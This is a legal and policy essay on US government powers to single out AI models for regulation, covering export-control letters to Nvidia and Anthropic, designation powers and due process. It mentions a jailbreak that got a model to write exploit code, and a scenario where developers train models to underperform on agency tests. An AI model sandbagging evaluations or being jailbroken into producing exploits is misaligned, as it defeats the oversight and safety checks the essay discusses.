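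The company often doesn't know, so paragraph (b) lets the bureau tell it. The bureau can amend the regulations for everyone or inform a company "individually by specific notice", in the wording PocketLaw reproduces. It must find an unacceptable risk that the item will be used for military intelligence. The company then needs a licence for the exports named in the notice, whatever it believes about its customers. The bureau can give the notice orally and follow up in writing within two working days. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) has a similar clause in section 744.9, which covers certain cameras for military users.

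Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA) provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. Commerce therefore doesn't have to take comments or hold a hearing before it sends a letter. The company can't ask a court to review the letter under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, the one MetLife used to defeat FSOC. A National Academies report notes that the earlier Export Administration Act of 1979 also exempted Commerce from judicial review under the APA, alone among the major export control statutes.

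Civil penalties are an exception, because Commerce can impose them only after a hearing. But a company would have to disobey the letter to get that hearing, and could face criminal charges for disobeying.

A company can still argue in court that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers. The second argument is hard to win. In 2022 Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made this argument after Commerce put it on a list of restricted foreign firms. The federal appeals court in Washington found the claim unlikely to succeed because the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

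### The chip letters of 2022

On 26 August 2022 the government informed the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. Nvidia disclosed the requirement five days later in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, warning that it could lose about $400 million in expected quarterly sales to China. Its competitor AMD also received new licence requirements.

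The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in peak performance and in how fast it exchanged data with other chips. An AI agency could likewise write a designation to cover a developer's later models if they were as capable as the designated one.

Nvidia did part of its work on the H100 in China, and it warned in its filing that the licence requirement could delay the chip. Within days, the government authorized the exports that Nvidia needed to finish it. The government also let Nvidia keep supporting its American A100 customers until March 2023 and keep shipping orders through Hong Kong until September 2023. The government could have learned of these problems by asking Nvidia first, as EPA did with the sterilization plants.

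The letters gave Commerce time to write a general rule, which followed on 7 October, six weeks after the notice to Nvidia. Commerce designed the rule to keep Chinese firms from getting the chips used to train and run AI models, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes. Its performance limits applied to every company, so a chip maker that hadn't received a letter could no longer sell what Nvidia couldn't. But once the limits were public, companies could design around them. Nvidia soon did so with the A800, a version of the A100 with a slower data link that put it just outside the limits.

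### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before providing either model to any destination or any "'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,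 Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the licence requirement the first known US export control on a particular frontier model.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible if he named a risk without giving supporting facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

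The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official said that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

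More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick 12 questions. Rep. Liccardo's office published them as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). The members asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to withdraw the requirement.

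Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting more than 100 US institutions use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

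Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Whether using a model is an export

It isn't clear that Commerce had the authority to send this letter. When someone abroad uses Fable, the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

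An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is more sceptical. Lutnick relied on section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, to restrict foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a 2018 power to place interim controls on emerging technology, which an expert quoted by Reuters said Commerce had never used before. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

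Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation may eventually give foreign users of a model much of what its weights would. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

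Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

Export controls are even less suited to the models that a designation power would mainly need to reach. The regulations generally exempt published software, so they do little once a developer has released an open-weight model. Many of the strongest sub-threshold models also come from Chinese companies, and a US export licence can't keep a model like GLM-5.3 out of China when its developer is based there.

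### What speed and secrecy gained

Commerce acted three days after the release. FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife, and even CAISI took one to five weeks to publish its tests of Chinese models. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, a 30-day notice period would have given attackers a month to use it.

One reason for the speed is that few officials had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter didn't go through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to formally approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

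Secrecy can also be useful, since a public order describing a jailbreak might teach people how to do it. But Commerce couldn't hide the shutdown of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic announced the order that night, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, leaving the government's evidence as the main thing still secret.

### What they cost

Nobody outside the government could test that evidence before the models went offline. Anthropic later ran its own tests, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that other models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check them fairly easily. If they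 are right, the licence requirement kept foreign users from an ability they could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company.

Kessler told the committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to CAISI. He didn't say what CAISI had found before the letter went out. According to Anthropic, CAISI has since tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. A comparison with other models might have taken a few days and settled much of the dispute. An agency that designates a model because it matches a named frontier model would have to make such a comparison first.

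The lack of public reasons also made it hard to rule out retaliation. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. An official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Section 744.22 concerns the risk of military intelligence use, not how cooperative the exporter has been.

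There is evidence on the other side. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had no obvious reason to invent a problem, and the government says it first asked for a voluntary pause. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat it had identified and the steps that would remove it.

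Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the officially voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. Other developers reading about the June letter could learn only that a disputed jailbreak might be enough to trigger a licence requirement. The threat of FSOC designation may also have changed how firms behaved, but those firms could read the council's guidance to see what it considered risky.

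In 2022 the general rule reduced this problem by replacing the chips named in the letters with published limits that applied to everyone. In 2026 Commerce withdrew the letter after private talks, without first adopting a general rule for AI models.

### Why a reporting duty needs less speed

A company that needs a licence has to stop selling its product until the government agrees, while a company with a reporting duty can keep selling as it prepares the reports. If Commerce was wrong about Fable, its mistake deprived hundreds of millions of people of access to the model for 18 days. A mistaken reporting order would have taken up some of Anthropic's staff time and perhaps compromised the confidentiality of some test results.

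The case for acting without notice is also weaker for a reporting duty. A report can't stop an attack that is already under way, so a few weeks' delay to hear from the developer does less harm. If the danger is only hours away, the agency needs a power to restrict the model, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, rather than designation for reporting.

Much of what the government finally obtained from Anthropic was information. The company promised to report malicious activity, tell officials about serious jailbreaks and give them early access to powerful new models. A reporting law could have required at least the first two from every covered developer before Fable's release. Instead, Commerce got these commitments from one company after shutting down its best models, and Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed.

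## Arguments for and against giving an AI agency the power

Few writers have argued directly for or against a designation power. Sexton wants one. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would add a similar provision to the FRONTIER Act, covering any model that scores high enough on benchmarks the Commerce Department would choose. Most of the other relevant arguments come from people who wanted something else, such as a better threshold or rules for companies instead of models.

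### Reaching the models that a number misses

The main argument for the power is that developers can make a capable model cheaply in too many ways for any compute threshold to cover. Besides distillation, further training and extra compute when the model runs, Ansari mentions expanding an existing model. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds methods such as pruning, which shrinks a finished model while keeping much of its ability. As a result, two equally capable models may face different rules.

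*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the American example of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024 alongside the much larger o1. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

One argument against the power is that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably pass any threshold that legislators set today, so the threshold would mostly miss models that only match what a leading model could do some months earlier. This argument is strong if the law is meant to warn the government about new abilities. It is weaker if the law is meant to limit misuse, because an open-weight model can give an old ability to people whom the leading developer would have blocked.

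An agency with the power to designate can find cases that an automatic rule misses, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did with its orders to the sterilization plants. But EPA knew where to look because it had old reports and data from other programs, and an AI agency would often have neither.

### Training just under the line

A company can avoid a threshold by planning a training run that stops just short of it. *Legal Considerations* connects this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit uncertainty about how to count compute, such as whether to count work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Regulators might respond by auditing training records, which would take up their time and the companies' without making anyone safer.

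Developers have less reason to stay under the compute threshold if the agency can designate their models anyway. Companies design around published limits when enough money is at stake, as Nvidia did with the A800 chip. But Nvidia was protecting hundreds of millions of dollars in quarterly sales, and few developers would give up useful compute just to avoid reporting. The argument is stronger if crossing the threshold also exposes a company to licensing or emergency orders.

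Designation also gives developers a new incentive to keep test scores low. A developer could train its model to do badly on the agency's known tests, or stop looking for dangerous abilities so that it has nothing to disclose. Less safety testing would be a worse result than developers making training runs slightly smaller to stay under the compute threshold.

### Keeping the number high

Designation should also appeal to people who worry about overregulation. Maldonado calls excessive coverage a "compliance tax" and objects that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover many more. If the agency can designate exceptional models individually, Congress doesn't have to set the threshold low enough to catch them. The EU's threshold is lower, so the Commission has less need to designate models.

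The drawback is that Congress would replace automatic coverage with a power that officials might not use. If the Commerce Department raised the threshold to 10^27 because it could designate any dangerous model below that level, but then never designated one, the law would cover fewer dangerous models than before. A high threshold is safe only if the agency regularly looks for models to designate.

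### Whether developers could plan

With a compute threshold, a developer planning a smaller training run knows it won't face the heavier rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats this certainty as one of the threshold's key advantages, and a designation power would reduce it.

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary cyber reviews, shows how uncertain coverage can become. Under the order, three agencies must develop a classified benchmark that determines when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities",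 although developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen calls the definition of a covered model the order's hardest provision to carry out. The administration still hadn't published its framework in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered.

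An agency could remove much of developers' uncertainty about designation by publishing its tests and naming the model it would use for comparison. Developers could then run the tests themselves before release. They still couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be designated, which matters for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Developers need to plan much less for a reporting duty that starts only when the agency issues an order.

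### How often a test would be wrong

Ball and Ramakrishnan call the dangerous properties of AI models "murky and contested" and doubt that a law can yet refer to them directly. *Legal Considerations* warns that capabilities are far harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder still. Comparing a model with a named one avoids measuring risk, but the tests will still misclassify some models. If very few models qualify, most of the models that even a fairly accurate test flags will be false positives.

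Suppose an agency screens 200 sub-threshold models, 4 of which match the frontier. If its test detects 90% of the matches and wrongly flags 5% of the other models, it will flag an average of 3.6 of the 4 matches and 9.8 of the other 196 models. Only about 27% of the flagged models will match the frontier.

The agency could then give the flagged models a second test. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the results improve sharply:

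| | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches flagged | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| Other models flagged | 9.8 | 0.49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 87% |
| Real matches missed | 0.4 | 0.76 |

In practice the errors may be related. If the answers to two public benchmarks have leaked into training data, the same models will score too high on both. If the second test wrongly confirmed half of the 9.8 mistaken flags, only 40% of the remaining flags would be right. A private test would therefore be a better second test than another public one.

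Whether the agency needs a second test depends on what a designation requires. If a mistaken reporting order costs a developer $100,000, several times what the consumer finance bureau estimated for an examination, the second test would avoid about $930,000 of mistaken orders. But it would also miss another 0.36 real matches on average. Even if the test were free, it would be worth running only if finding a real match was worth less than about $2.6 million.

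If a mistaken order instead took a model off the market and cost its developer $50 million, the second test would prevent about $466 million of harm. It would be worth running unless finding a real match was worth more than about $1.3 billion. An agency that only requires reports can reasonably act on evidence that would be far too weak to justify a ban.

### Small and open-weight developers

The Center for Data Innovation warned in its 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that reporting duties could discourage open-source AI projects. Some of these projects have no clear owner, and their contributors may work informally in several countries. But the Center also asked the Commerce Department to base reporting on performance instead of compute, which could bring more of these projects under the rule.

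The companies behind the strongest open-weight models can usually afford to write reports. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips for Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $4 million. A small team that modifies someone else's model is a harder case. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover anyone whose changes make a model meet the Commerce Department's threshold. A few people who fine-tuned an open-weight model to be better at hacking might face penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to report. The government would have good reason to want their report, but the bill's list of factors for setting a penalty doesn't specifically mention the developer's size.

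A developer's nationality may matter more than size. Many of the best sub-threshold models are Chinese, and a US agency would struggle to make developers such as Moonshot AI or Z.ai report. The bill would let the Commerce Department investigate abroad where the law allows, but the department couldn't easily collect penalties there. Foreign companies with American customers would have some reason to cooperate. If foreign developers didn't cooperate, the duties might fall mostly on American ones, although designating a Chinese model could still warn the US businesses that use it. Reporting duties based on a compute threshold are also hard to enforce against foreign developers.

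### Punishing or favouring particular firms

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the government's actions against Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 as a de facto licensing scheme. It calls for enforceable rules whose consequences don't depend on "political whims". *Legal Considerations* raises the related concern that an overly broad definition of a frontier model would let unelected officials choose which models to regulate.

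A designation power would give officials some discretion. But the government restricted Anthropic's models without such a power. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise. Leaving designation out of the law wouldn't remove officials' discretion, and might leave them with only harsher tools.

Requiring a company to report is also a poor way to punish it, especially if the law limits how the government can use the reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to respond to threats to national security or public safety.

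Favouritism would be harder to detect than punishment. A company that thinks its designation is unfair can challenge it, but if officials choose not to designate a favoured company's model, competitors may never know. Publishing the results for every model the agency tests would make favouritism harder to hide.

### A power that nobody uses

The record of other agencies supports critics who think an AI agency would not use the power. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has not designated a firm since 2014, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau both left their powers unused for years.

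Bullock considers a similar objection to the June 2026 draft, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, so the department might do little with new powers at first. Bullock still thinks it may be worth passing the basic legal framework, because political attitudes can change quickly and the government can't build expertise in a few days or months. The EPA's experience fits this argument, since the agency could act on ethylene oxide within weeks by using a power Congress had granted decades earlier.

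### What the agency can't see

Under a reporting law, most of the information the agency receives is about companies the law already covers. To find a capable model from any other developer, the agency would have to rely on its own tests, independent researchers, the public or the developer's competitors. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 show that competitors can produce useful evidence, but the agency would need to repeat such tests because competitors have an interest in the outcome.

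This would skew the agency's choices towards open-weight models, which it can download and study. A closed model might be more dangerous but escape attention because its developer shares less. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department issue subpoenas, but only to determine whether someone had complied with the law, and an undesignated developer would have no reports to file.

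Congress could let the agency request test results from undesignated developers, as FSOC can request data from undesignated firms. That would help the agency decide which models to designate, but it would also burden companies the law supposedly exempts, because a developer that has to answer pages of questions to show that it needn't report is in effect already reporting.

The problem is serious because one of the main purposes of frontier regulation, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is to collect evidence before dangerous abilities emerge. If an agency must prove that a model is dangerous before it can request information about it, the request will often come too late.

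### Designation after training

A designation usually comes too late for the government to ask for precautions during training, because nobody can fully test a model before it exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers it untenable to wait for evidence of capability when a model could cause serious harm or be stolen. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess.

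The delay is a bigger problem when a developer releases a model's weights openly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after Z.ai had released the weights, so people would already have been downloading the model even if an agency had designated it the day the assessment came out.

Designation is more useful if it also covers the developer's next model. The AI Incident Reporting Act would designate developers as well as models. CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.2 when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so an agency could have designated the company by then. If Z.ai had complied, the agency might have received information about GLM-5.3, the more dangerous model, before its weights were public. But a developer's next model may be less capable, so some developers would have to report on models of little interest.

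### Three alternatives

Congress could instead lower the compute threshold, put a performance test in the statute or cover companies by their spending. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, both probably below 10^26 operations, show how the results would differ:

| Approach | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 for light duties | Covered | Not covered | Yes |
| Performance test in the statute | Probably covered | Probably covered | No |
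| Company spending | Covered | Depends on Moonshot's spending | Yes |
| Designation | If the agency acts | If the agency acts | Usually not |

#### A lower number for light duties

A law could require model reports and incident reports for models above 10^25 operations and save heavier duties for those above 10^26. This design follows Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude test should bring light duties. It also leaves officials no choice about whom to cover.

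But gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would all still fall below the threshold. To cover them, Congress would have to set it at about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training a model with that much compute costs roughly $3 million in chips at 2024 prices. If algorithms keep improving at the pace found in earlier research, the threshold would also have to halve every nine months. The Institute for Law & AI told California's AI policy group that updating thresholds is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. King would at least let the Under Secretary lower the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which the July bill doesn't allow.

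#### A performance test in the statute

California's SB 1047 briefly had a performance test, and King proposes a similar test based on benchmarks that the Commerce Department could keep up to date. Maldonado would have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and revise it regularly.

These tests cover a model without a separate decision by the agency, so officials have less room to favour particular developers. But each developer has to work out whether its model qualifies, and may break the law if it gets the answer wrong. With designation, the agency has to do that work.

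King would cover a model that scored high enough on *any one* of several benchmarks, which would also increase the number of mistakes. If five independent tests each wrongly flagged 5% of the 196 ordinary models in the earlier example, about 44 would fail at least one. The agency could use the same benchmarks to pick models for closer study, without making every high score trigger legal duties.

#### Company spending

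Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. They count five to ten US firms developing frontier models. A law could then require reports on all of a covered company's important models, including small ones such as o1-mini. The company would know in advance whether it was covered and couldn't change that by shrinking one training run. The agency could also ask about models the company used only internally.

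Spending is a poor test for a small company that has found a more efficient method or distilled someone else's model. King's proposal to put developers with either high revenue or high spending in the FRONTIER Act's top tier wouldn't solve this, because such a company might have neither.

Congress could combine the two approaches by covering large companies based on their spending and using designation for the rest. The agency would then have far fewer models to consider, but they would come from the small and foreign developers it knows least about.

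## Procedural protections for designated developers

If Congress lets an agency designate models below the compute threshold, the agency will sometimes make mistakes. The Constitution and existing statutes give developers only limited ways to contest a designation, so most of their protection would have to come from the law that authorizes designation. Because designation would only require developers to file reports, a fair procedure could take about six weeks from first notice to final order.

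### The legal minimum

*Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (Justice Moody, 1908), the older of the two Denver tax cases, shows what a hearing for a singled-out party has to include. Denver planned to tax landowners for paving their street and gave them 30 days to object in writing. Some of them filed a paper with 11 objections, including that the tax was arbitrary and exceeded the benefit to their land. The city council then met without telling them and imposed the tax. The Court held that the chance to object in writing wasn't enough. The owners should also have been able to support their objections with argument, however brief, and if necessary with evidence, however informal.

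*Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915) concerned a 40% rise in property valuations across a whole city. Justice Holmes reasoned for the Supreme Court that government couldn't function if everyone affected by a general rule had a right to argue against it individually. He said their protection was their power, direct or indirect, over the officials who made the rule.

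An AI agency wouldn't owe developers individual hearings on its choice of tests, but it couldn't safely avoid a hearing about a particular model by calling the designation a rule. FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* notes that the question of notice and a hearing becomes more urgent when a regulation applies only to an identifiable group.

Courts decide how much of a hearing the Constitution requires by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including its costs. The Court allowed the government to stop paying benefits before holding an evidentiary hearing. A developer that has to file reports usually has less at stake than a person losing an income, so it probably has no constitutional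 right to a trial-type hearing.

Orders from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sterilization plants allow a rough version of this calculation. EPA dropped 2 of the 31 plants, or about 6%, because of written replies. If a mistaken AI designation cost a developer $100,000 and replies prevented mistaken designations in the same share of cases, they would save about $6,500 per notice on average. That probably justifies a few days of work. A hearing with witnesses that cost the two sides $50,000 would be worth holding only if it prevented a mistake in at least half of all cases. This comparison would change if the reports could expose a valuable trade secret, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

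The Administrative Procedure Act's trial-type rules might not help a developer even if Congress called for a hearing "on the record". Harrington and Sheffner list several exceptions, including decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". An agency that designated a model based only on its test scores could argue that this exception applied. The Act does require an agency to give its grounds for denying a request, which would help a developer whose petition to end a designation had failed.

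### What recent Supreme Court rulings change

Vague statutory wording has become riskier since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *Legal Considerations* cites a 2010 rule in which the Energy Department read "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small, but a court deferred to the department. Today the court would choose the better reading itself. If an AI law covered models "equivalent" to frontier models without defining the term, judges might have to decide how close two benchmark scores must be. Congress can avoid this by expressly telling the agency to define equivalence.

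Congress also has to guide the agency's choice, because the Constitution bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power. The current test requires only an "intelligible principle", and courts have accepted standards as loose as "generally fair and equitable". Some justices have wanted a stricter test. A requirement that a designated model match a named model above the compute threshold would be fairly safe under either test.

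*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) affects penalties more than designation. The Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't fine a hedge fund manager for fraud in its own tribunal, because the manager had a right to a jury. A designation order doesn't fine anyone, so an agency official can probably issue it. If a developer then fails to report, it is safer for the government to seek the penalty in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General or a state attorney general already has to sue to collect.

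The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the President can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, because the commission exercises executive power. An official who designates AI models would exercise the same kind of power, so Congress probably couldn't protect that official from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling left open whether the President can directly fire officials whom a department head appoints. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be such an official. The ruling may also affect the administrative law judges who hear cases inside agencies.

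Developers therefore can't count on an independent decision-maker, which makes the procedure more important. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedural rules for agencies. Congress could also create a panel of experts who would review the agency's tests and publish their advice. The Court left open the possibility of protecting members of a body from removal if the body exercises no executive power, and there is a good argument that a purely advisory panel qualifies.

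### Reports that a developer must publish

The First Amendment limits how far the government can make a company speak. Under *Zauderer* (1985), courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. They are much stricter about laws that compel opinions. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for X Corp. against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The month before, the same court had kept blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments would have gone to the state on request, not to the public, so keeping a report confidential doesn't remove the First Amendment problem.

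A model's release date and test scores are facts, but a statement that the model could help cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, and a developer that had just lost a dispute over designation might strongly disagree with it. The law could require the developer to publish its test results and describe its safeguards, and leave the agency to publish its own view that the model matches a frontier model. The developer could add its objections without causing any delay.

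The model report requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would need changes if small developers' models could be designated. The report must include risk assessments that a developer conducted under its safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A small company with a designated model could therefore comply by publishing little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. If Congress wants test results from such a company, it must require them in the designation clause.

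### The five existing powers compared

| | European Commission, AI models | FSOC, financial firms | Consumer finance bureau | EPA, individual plants | Commerce Department letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The Commission | Two-thirds of voting members, including the Treasury Secretary | The director | The Administrator | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Evidence standard | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the models in the top class | Distress or activities that could threaten financial stability | Reasonable cause to find that conduct poses risks to consumers | Reporting is warranted by toxicity, location, past releases or other factors | Unacceptable risk of military intelligence use |
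| Notice before the decision | Yes, with grounds | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with a summary of the evidence | Not required, but EPA gave it in 2021 | None |
| Time to respond | At least 10 working days | 30 days to request a hearing | 30 days | None required; 30 days in 2021 | None |
| Court review | General Court, within two months | District court, within 30 days; arbitrary-and-capricious test | Ordinary review of agency action | Ordinary review of agency action | Only constitutional claims or clear excess of power |
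| Exit | Request after six months, with new reasons | Yearly review | Petition after two years, then yearly | No procedure, but no form is due for a year below the pounds threshold | No set criteria or procedure |

Heavier burdens don't consistently come with more protection. A letter from the Commerce Department can shut down a product the day it arrives, yet the company has fewer rights than a lender facing an examination. The AI Act's test is the easiest to adapt because it compares one model with others, but six months is a long wait for a developer whose model may soon be obsolete.

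### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as a template

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model, but many of its protections would also suit a reporting power. Before issuing even a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too urgent for these steps, the Secretary must explain the urgency in writing and, promptly after the order, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

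The developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days, and may appoint a hearing officer to conduct it. The developer gets all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

A developer that asks on the tenth day gets a decision by the fortieth, and the provisional order lapses on the forty-fifth unless the Secretary has issued a final one. If it asks on the first day, it gets a decision by the thirty-first, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

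The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". In the earlier example of 200 screened models, only 27% of the models flagged by one test matched the frontier. That might support a reasonable belief, but it falls well short of the higher standard. Among models that a second, independent test also flagged, the figure was 87%. An agency could therefore send a notice based on one test and require two for the final order.

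Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. An appeal is due within 30 days of the judgment. A company might reasonably object to waiting 45 days for a judge if the Secretary had suspended its product, but that wait is easier to accept for a reporting duty, particularly if the developer doesn't have to publish anything before the final order.

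### Seeing and answering the evidence

Choosing the criteria in advance takes longer than any other protection, but it needn't delay an individual case. *Legal Considerations* notes that White House review of a significant rule typically adds several months to the usual steps of a rulemaking. AI tests could be obsolete by then. Congress could have the agency set its general method by rule and replace individual tests by publishing a notice 60 days before it uses the new ones. The notice would explain what a private test measures and how the agency scores it, but wouldn't reveal the questions.

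If the Secretary has published methods that bear on a finding, Section 8 requires a technical assessment to apply them before the finding is final. MetLife won its case partly because FSOC had departed from its own guidance, and a rule like this would make such a departure easier to spot.

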